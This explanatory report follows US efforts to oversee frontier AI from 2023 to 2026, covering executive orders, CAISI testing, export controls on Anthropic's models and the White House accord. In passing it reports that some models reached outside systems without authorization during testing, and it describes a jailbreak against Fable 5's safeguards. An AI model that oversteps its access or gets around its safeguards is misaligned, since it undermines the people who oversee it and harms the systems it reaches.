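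Another possibility is that OpenAI gave up very little by making the original request, since according to Altman's answer to Mazie Hirono, its existing models would not have needed a license. Eight days after the 2023 hearing, he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law, but he took this back two days later. The company had also lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models out of the law's strictest category. OpenAI therefore supported a regulator that did not exist while resisting rules that were close to taking effect, and it took a similar approach to SB 1047. This explanation fits Microsoft less well, because Microsoft's plan would have put new duties on its own data centers.

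Politics had changed too. In *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Peter Wildeford contrasted the two testimonies and attributed the shift to business interest and the new political climate. Altman testified in 2023 before a Democratic chairman who wanted ideas for regulating AI, and in 2025 before Cruz, under a president who had repealed Biden's AI order. The new climate would explain why Smith moved in the same direction as Altman, and why OpenAI became friendlier to federal review once the Trump administration began to conduct it. It does not explain why Anthropic, which faced the same officials, funded the other side of the argument.

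The dates best fit the explanation that OpenAI asked for regulation when asking carried little risk, and then the political climate changed. Altman called prior approval disastrous four months after the Romney group's licensing bill had lapsed without a vote. If this explanation is right, the company mostly adjusted to what Washington already wanted, though a sincere change of mind could have played some part.

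## What did President Biden set up without Congress, and what survived?

While Schumer was still planning his forums, the Biden administration began using its existing powers to create substitutes for an agency. It collected promises from companies, required developers to report the largest training runs, and opened a small testing office in the Commerce Department. President Trump ended the reporting requirement on his first day back in office. The testing office is still open but has been renamed twice.

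### The company commitments

On July 21, 2023, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists their eight promises. They would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers including biological and cyber risks. They would also guard the weights of unreleased models, share information about risks with governments and each other, and publish what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

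The testing promise resembled what Altman had wanted a license to require, but it set no passing score and gave no official the power to fail a model. The July version also covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company could have released a model only as powerful as GPT-4 without testing it and still kept the promise. In September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

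*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises, using 30 yes-or-no questions answered from what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores reflect what companies disclosed as much as what they did. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses against theft, and for most of the commitments, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. The White House had not set up any way to check compliance, so two years later outsiders still could not tell which promises the companies had kept.

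### Executive Order 14110

President Biden went further on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). Most of it instructed federal departments, which a president can do without new legislation. To require private companies to report to the government, he needed a statute, and he chose the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The act lets a president put defense orders ahead of a factory's other orders and demand information from industry. Biden therefore presented the reporting requirement as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense.

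The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The developer had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of its safety tests, including any on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself

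Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The cutoff was 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster at the cutoff would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. The government would therefore learn about machines that could train a reportable model even if nobody had started training one. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, a requirement close to the check Microsoft had suggested in its licensing plan.

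Few companies had anything to report at first. Outside estimates put the computing used to train GPT-4 at roughly a fifth of the threshold. Biden had instructed the Commerce Secretary to update the threshold regularly, and those updates would have mattered more as developers learned to train capable models with less computing.

If a developer had reported in 2024 that its new model gave testers real help with a biological weapon, officials would have known before the public did. They could have warned other agencies, prepared for the release and asked the company to wait. But the reporting section gave Commerce no power to approve, delay or forbid the release, and it set no standard that a model had to meet. Officials also could not easily have embarrassed the company by publishing the results, because the act generally protects information that a company submits in confidence. Willfully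 refusing to report was a crime, but the maximum penalty was a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

Critics argued that a law about wartime production could not be used to require regular reports on commercial software. No court settled the question. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to require quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

Three months after the order, Turner Lee and Malamud (2024) warned in *How Congress can secure Biden’s AI legacy* that without legislation Biden's guidelines might remain "toothless and transitory". "Transitory" was right, but "toothless" was a little too harsh, since the reporting duty did bind companies.

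### The AI Safety Institute

Biden's order told NIST to write guidelines for testing dangerous models. Days later the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would do much of this work within NIST. NIST suited the role because it had scientists and a good reputation with industry, but it cannot make or enforce rules, so neither could the institute. The Commerce Secretary could require companies to submit reports under the Defense Production Act, but the institute had to rely on their voluntary cooperation.

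In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it study their major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Signing was voluntary, and either company could have released a model whatever the tests found.

The institute also had little money. It started with about $10 million a year, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, gives the same figure for 2026. That is about an eighth of what the British institute gets. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent the equivalent of more than half the US institute's annual budget on federal lobbying in the first six months of 2026.

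Of the five conditions for carrying out the 2023 proposals, the institute came closest on staff and budget, but it relied on money that Congress could withhold in any year. The bill that would have given it a legal basis expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

### January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, in an order that also canceled dozens of Biden's other directives. This ended the duty to submit safety test results after less than fifteen months. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that Trump considered the duty overly burdensome and bad for innovation. On January 23, he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. It required officials to review everything their departments had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal.

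President Trump could end the reporting duty by signing an order because President Biden had created it that way. If Commerce had finished its reporting rule, the new administration would normally have had to propose a repeal, take public comments and defend its reasons in court. It could have stopped enforcing the rule in the meantime, but companies would have had to consider that enforcement might resume. If Congress had written the duty into law, Trump would have needed a majority in the House and probably 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it.

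The 2023 commitments survived, at least on paper. They were the companies' own promises, so a president could not revoke them, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody withdrew them when the order was revoked. The companies intended to follow them until regulation on the same subjects took effect, which has not happened in the United States. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact. According to ABC News, his administration has not said how it will monitor this pact either.

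### From safety institute to CAISI

Revoking the order did not close the institute, an office of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have closed it, but in June 2025 he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission.

The center became the industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. It would still evaluate models under voluntary agreements, but would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a phrase from the current version of its mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It would also look for hidden backdoors in foreign models and help protect American companies from foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. The mission does not mention bias and discrimination, which the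 2023 commitments had covered, or a model's escape from human control, which Biden's order had named as a danger, although the words "such as" could include the latter.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates for more federal oversight, reacted fairly warmly. Its president, Brad Carson, thought the focus on security and model evaluation was sound and said lawmakers now had to provide the resources and authority.

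The testing continued and seems to have grown. On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often handed over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that evaluators could see what the underlying model could do. The agreements also allowed tests in classified facilities. According to MeriTalk, the center had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's priorities.

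The Commerce Department then deleted the announcement from its website without explanation. Visitors to the page first got an error message and were later redirected to the center's home page, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Some federal officials had questioned whether the government should hold unreleased models, since foreign spies might try to steal them, but there is no evidence that this was the reason. Removing the announcement did not necessarily end the agreements. The following month, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the center to play a meaningful part in that review.

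### A third name and no permanent director

The center's leadership was much less stable than its testing. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of starting. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Jamie Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has filled in since.

By October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after the president's preferred term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that month that the White House planned to take over three of the center's senior officials. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited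 both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

ABC News reported in November, citing two unnamed former officials, that center officials had recently been reporting informally to the White House. Critics worried that political appointees could soften or bury an unwelcome finding. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the center more money and attention. Both could be right. A statute could have specified who ran the center and whom it reported to. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill to write the center into law, but the bill had not become law when the White House intervened.

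The same article states that the center had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress began asking why in August, but some of the center's work did come out later that year. In October, Scale AI released a test of chemical risks that it had made in partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). By early December, NIST had posted the center's guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks, open for comment until February 22, 2027. Congress had asked about the missing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, which are the ones a buyer, a rival laboratory or a senator would most want to read.

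The testing probably lasted because both sides benefited. Companies got expert testers with access to classified knowledge about weapons, and one office to deal with instead of several. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money. The government learned what the models could do. A reporting requirement offered companies much less, and it needed a president willing to impose it.

### Did executive action ease the pressure on Congress?

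Biden's order may have weakened support for a new agency, because senators with doubts about one could say that somebody was already dealing with the problem. Biden signed the order midway through Schumer's forums, as senators were losing interest in them, but attendance at a long series of closed meetings would probably have fallen anyway.

In July 2023 the White House promised to pursue a bipartisan law as well as an executive order, and Biden used the order to ask Congress for a privacy law. Turner Lee and Malamud treated the order's weaknesses as a reason for Congress to hurry. Romney and his three colleagues published their licensing plan almost six months after the order, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so they evidently did not think the order's reporting requirement was enough.

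Congress created no AI regulator in the nearly two years after Biden's order was revoked in January 2025, which suggests that the order had not been holding back demand for a law. This is weak evidence, because Republicans took control of Congress and the White House that same month, and most of them did not want a regulator with or without the order.

There is better evidence that executive action changed what Congress argued about. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a body that could license models. Once the institute existed, Schumer's group asked for money for it, and Cantwell and Young tried to make it permanent. So the bill on frontier models that got furthest would have kept an office that could not stop a release. Biden's role in creating the institute also hurt its standing with Cruz and other Republicans. Trump's officials later kept the testing and signed up three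 more companies, so these Republicans may have objected in 2024 less to the testing than to the president who started it.

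## How did a government opposed to AI licensing come to review models before release?

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration tested whatever models companies chose to share and let the companies decide what to release. That changed after Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic restricted who could use it. The administration had treated AI safety rules mainly as a burden on American companies, but a model that might help someone hack into a bank or a power plant was also a national security problem.

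This probably made oversight easier to defend inside the administration. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worked behind the scenes to encourage some of it, including voluntary reviews of new models. Officials could also use existing national security laws without asking Congress for new ones.

### Executive Order 14409

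On May 21, Trump postponed signing an order on advanced AI, and he signed it on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". Much of the rest covers defending government networks, hospitals and banks against hackers.

Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review. Defense was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. The three departments only had to consult the Commerce Department, although its testing center, CAISI, already had agreements with the main developers.

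The review starts with classified tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies set a threshold, and a model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the president's cyber and science advisers and other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning where the threshold was.

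A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model. If the NSA designates the model, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the order does not define who qualifies. It describes early access as a way to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers had the same tool.

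The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, not the public one. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for another month, the public would wait about two months. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. It also has no procedure for a model that the government's testers consider too dangerous to release.

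Only cyber capabilities count toward the threshold. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, although CAISI might still test it under its separate agreements.

Clause 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves all of departments' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

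### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on June 9. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reported that on June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and a more powerful related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users.

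The order came as a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that he required a license from his department before any foreign national could use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The administration imposed this requirement on two frontier models ten days after the president disclaimed mandatory licensing. Americans also lost access to the models as a result, although the requirement formally applied only to foreigners.

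The government did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the basis was most likely the 2018 export control law. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a license for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never used one this broadly.

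Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company reviewed a report it believed had prompted the order and disagreed that it justified a recall. It described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the method found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models could discover them too.

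Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders could not check its account because the government did not release its evidence. But Anthropic said the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, officials had a chance to object before hundreds of millions of people had the model. The British AI Security Institute and several private organizations took part in the same tests, and no tester had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

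The government also made the decision with unusually little consultation between agencies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The agencies that Trump had just told to judge the cyber capabilities of frontier models therefore had no formal part in the only decision that took any of those models off the market.

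The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list after deciding that safeguards were adequate to keep the model out of the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and report malicious activity. It also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The promise about future models may be the most lasting result of the episode, because it gives the government a say in launches that the June order did not mention.

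Anthropic also began blocking more cybersecurity requests and passing them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Free Press Journal reported that, according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers had tested both the new and old safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described CAISI's findings accurately, the case for the recall looks rather weak, because Lutnick's department had found the old safeguards inadequate less than three weeks earlier.

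Anthropic repeated on June 12 that it supported the government having the power to block a release, but only "as part of a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear" and based on technical facts.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26, the same day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos 5. Instead, at the government's request, the company gave the model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on July 8.

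Altman wrote around the same time that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like the government "picking the customers", as The Jerusalem Post reported. A delay costs a developer a few weeks of revenue, but a government say in who gets a model first could matter more, because those companies can build products with it while their competitors wait.

OpenAI appears to have held the model back because officials asked it to. No binding order like the one Anthropic received has come to light, and the departments had not yet finished the framework for voluntary reviews when OpenAI went through the process. But refusing would have been a considerable risk, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models two weeks earlier.

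### The unpublished framework

The departments' 60 days ran out on August 1. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details, and the administration did not publish the framework.

Twenty-eight organizations asked the president on September 9 to release the White House AI framework publicly, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signers, who disagreed about much else in AI policy, included the Center for American Progress, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, and the R Street Institute, which had opposed a Department of AI in 2023. They accepted that the government might have to keep some parts secret, but wanted it to disclose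 the standards and the procedure. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and make regulatory capture easier. They also said Congress needed to see the framework before writing a law on the same subject.

The framework was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute had tested Fable 5 before launch.

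A startup can find out whether a new model needs a review only by asking the government, because the published June order contains no threshold, the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished. Large developers can at least draw on their experience of earlier reviews. By early October the Commerce Department had managed reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Curi's sources told her.

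### Was this licensing in practice?

Conner argued that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps gave the president the same powers to decide what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, had reached a similar conclusion by June 26. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

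The White House maintains that it does not approve releases. The order supports this, since it makes participation voluntary and sets no penalty for staying out.

Anthropic's case is hard to reconcile with the White House's position. For 18 days the company could not offer Fable 5 to foreigners without a government license, and it resumed public access only after Lutnick withdrew the requirement. OpenAI's case is less clear. It waited twelve days when officials asked, and it may have been cooperating, protecting itself or both. It would be easier to tell if a developer had released a covered model after the government asked it to wait, but none is known to have done so. Altman disliked the arrangement but complied, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not feel free to refuse.

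Still, a licensing system normally applies the same requirement to every company in the same position. Anthropic got a binding order with criminal penalties, while OpenAI got a request. The administration withdrew its controls in less than three weeks and is not known to have used them against another model since. The process was less regular than "licensing" implies, but calling it "voluntary" would leave out the order to Anthropic.

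The unequal treatment worried Conner more than the controls themselves, which he thought might have been legitimate. The Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, and the two were fighting in court. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against that, since OpenAI had recently signed a contract to work on the department's classified systems.

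Conner also imagined worse abuses. A president could clear a model from a company in which his family had invested and hold back a competitor's, or give one party's national committee early access before an election. There is no evidence that either has happened. But because the letters are private and the framework is unpublished, people outside the government might not learn of such abuses for a long time.

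Neither the review nor the export controls would carry out the 2023 proposals under the five conditions set out at the start:

| Condition | Review under Executive Order 14409 | Export controls of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has given it the job of overseeing frontier models | No; a president's order | No; probably a 2018 law on exports |
| It can stop a release | No; it can only ask | In practice, yes |
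| It has its own staff and budget | No; it borrows from several agencies | Yes, but for export control in general |
| It publishes its rules | No; secret benchmark and framework | No; private letter |
| A developer can appeal | No; the order creates no enforceable rights | Very little; the 2018 law exempts export decisions from most ordinary court review |

Altman and Lindsey Graham had agreed in 2023 that the government should be able to take away a developer's permission. The administration found a way to do roughly that, but without the published tests Altman had wanted or a clear way for Anthropic to contest the decision. Conner wanted Congress to keep the power but write it into law as a temporary one, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

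### The September accord

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing, in some cases without authorization. In September Trump suggested that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely, but about a week later he chose a much gentler approach.

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined Biden's commitments in 2023, did not sign.

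The accord calls for four layers of control. During training and use, each company would monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, including cyber, biological and chemical ones, and make sure the models did not break into other systems. A separate internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check it again. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixed any problems.

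Banks organize their financial controls in much the same way. The design has one clear advantage over the June order in that it covers models throughout training and use, not only in the weeks before release. But none of the four layers includes the government or gives anyone outside the company the power to hold back a model.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start". David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both views are consistent with the text, which says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

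The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, expects this to grow into a self-regulatory organization like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. He warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that nobody would trust the six companies to define safety, choose what to measure and judge their own results. He suggested adding members such as banks, hospitals and public-interest groups, and a government overseer who could hear their complaints.

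Federal law requires most stockbrokers to join the financial authority, which can fine them or bar them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the authority. Without a similar law, an AI body could only expel a company that broke its rules, and the company could go on releasing models.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force to take charge of all this, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He once led the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he has experience of supervising an industry that partly regulates itself. The three vice chairs are:

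- Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department, who is building a system for AI companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents
- Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who is consulting industries such as energy and finance
- Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025

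The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Counted from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last topic at least suggests that the administration has become more interested in the risk that developers cannot control their models, which was not named in its 2025 mission for CAISI.

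At its first meeting, the leaders did not discuss any new laws or rules, but they warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, half-hearted fixes or "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The administration is divided over how much further to go. Bessent and Wiles favor some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that it would slow development or protect the leading companies from competition, the same complaint Marc Andreessen made about licensing in 2023. Michael is a vice chair of the task force, so its leadership is divided too.

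Kupor told Curi that the worst course would be to regulate based on "a static set of knowledge". He said it was too early to know what the task force would recommend, but suggested it might end up dividing AI regulation among existing agencies, which is close to what Google and IBM had proposed three years earlier.

### The deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when task force leaders met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed what they agreed:

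| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

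Most of these are promises to set something up. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the audit itself has no deadline. The board review is an even weaker commitment, because the White House said only that each company "will aim to" hold the meeting by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

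*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. The company would probably face bad publicity and an unpleasant call from the White House. The task force's October warning about how companies handle incidents did not name a punishment either.

Kupor and other officials think securities law will help push companies to fix or disclose the problems auditors find. Once an auditor has told a company's directors that a safety control is failing, directors who ignore the report may face lawsuits from shareholders, and a company that hides the problem from investors may be committing fraud. This argument is reasonable for Google, Meta and Nvidia, whose shares trade publicly, but weaker for OpenAI, which had just postponed its stock market listing. Securities law also protects investors, whose interests sometimes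 differ from the public's, and it only works if the auditor looks hard enough to find the problem.

The administration could send another export control letter like the one Lutnick sent in June, but that would be hard to justify against a company whose only offense was hiring its auditor late.

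## Can Congress still create an AI regulator?

In 2025 and early 2026, Congress and the White House argued less about creating a federal AI regulator than about stopping the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's large tax and spending bill. The Senate can pass that kind of budget bill with a simple majority, so the moratorium could have become law without Democratic votes. To fit the budget rules, the Senate's version would have put some of a state's federal broadband funding at risk if the state enforced such laws.

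On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians, had negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, but she abandoned it and offered the amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted for her amendment once he had clearly lost, so the count overstates how united the senators were. Still, Republican governors and attorneys general had objected to the moratorium, and a party that wanted light regulation could not get the moratorium through the Senate even when a filibuster could not block it.

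### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a new frontier model law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had noted that July that state bills were moving from liability toward transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They also have to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million, but the law doesn't let state officials block a model's release.

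New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to oversee frontier developers and report on them every year. The office cannot license models, but New York will have a permanent AI oversight office established by law before the federal government does.

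### The price of a federal bill

On December 11, 2025, about a week before Hochul signed, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and again threatened to withhold broadband money from states. Because a president cannot cancel state laws by order, he also asked his advisers to draft legislation that would do so.

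The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), published in March, recommended that Congress override state laws that placed "undue burdens" on AI and bar states from regulating AI development. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, their zoning powers over data centers, and control of their own use of AI. The framework also said Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It preferred to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards, which was close to what Google and IBM had wanted in 2023.

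One possible bargain was to preempt state laws in exchange for federal duties on developers. OpenAI and Google had asked for preemption in 2025 and the White House wanted it, while most supporters of safety rules wanted the duties. Each new state law made preemption more valuable to the companies. But supporters of regulation now had state laws to lose. A weak federal law that replaced SB 53 could leave them worse off than no federal law, which had not been true in 2023.

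### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered that bargain on June 4, 2026, in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It was a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

The draft would have written CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, into law for three years and authorized $100 million a year for it, about ten times its budget. The center would have licensed private auditors, which the draft called independent verification organizations, rather than AI developers. Every developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire one of these auditors at least twice a year.

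The auditors would have judged whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Catastrophic risk meant a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, crimes by an unsupervised model or a loss of control. Gary Marcus had asked for a similar weighing of benefits and harms in 2023, but before release and with the government able to act on the result.

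Under the June draft, an auditor who concluded that a model had become too dangerous would have had seven days to tell the center. The developer would have had another seven to say what it planned to do. The draft's frontier provisions did not let the center keep the model off the market in the meantime. The Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to $1 million a day and a court order to comply, but ignoring the auditor's advice was not among the listed audit violations.

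In exchange, states would have lost, for three years, the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still have regulated what happened after release. News reports disagreed about which laws this would affect. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would displace laws in California, New York and Illinois, while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois's new law would survive. The confusion is understandable because laws like SB 53 cover both stages. A duty to manage risks inside the laboratory looks like regulation of development, but a duty to publish a report when a model goes on sale probably does not.

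The reaction suggests that Obernolte and Trahan had asked for too much. Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Some conservatives also objected to overriding the states. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the White House as skeptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers doubted the draft would get out of committee.

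### The first FRONTIER Act

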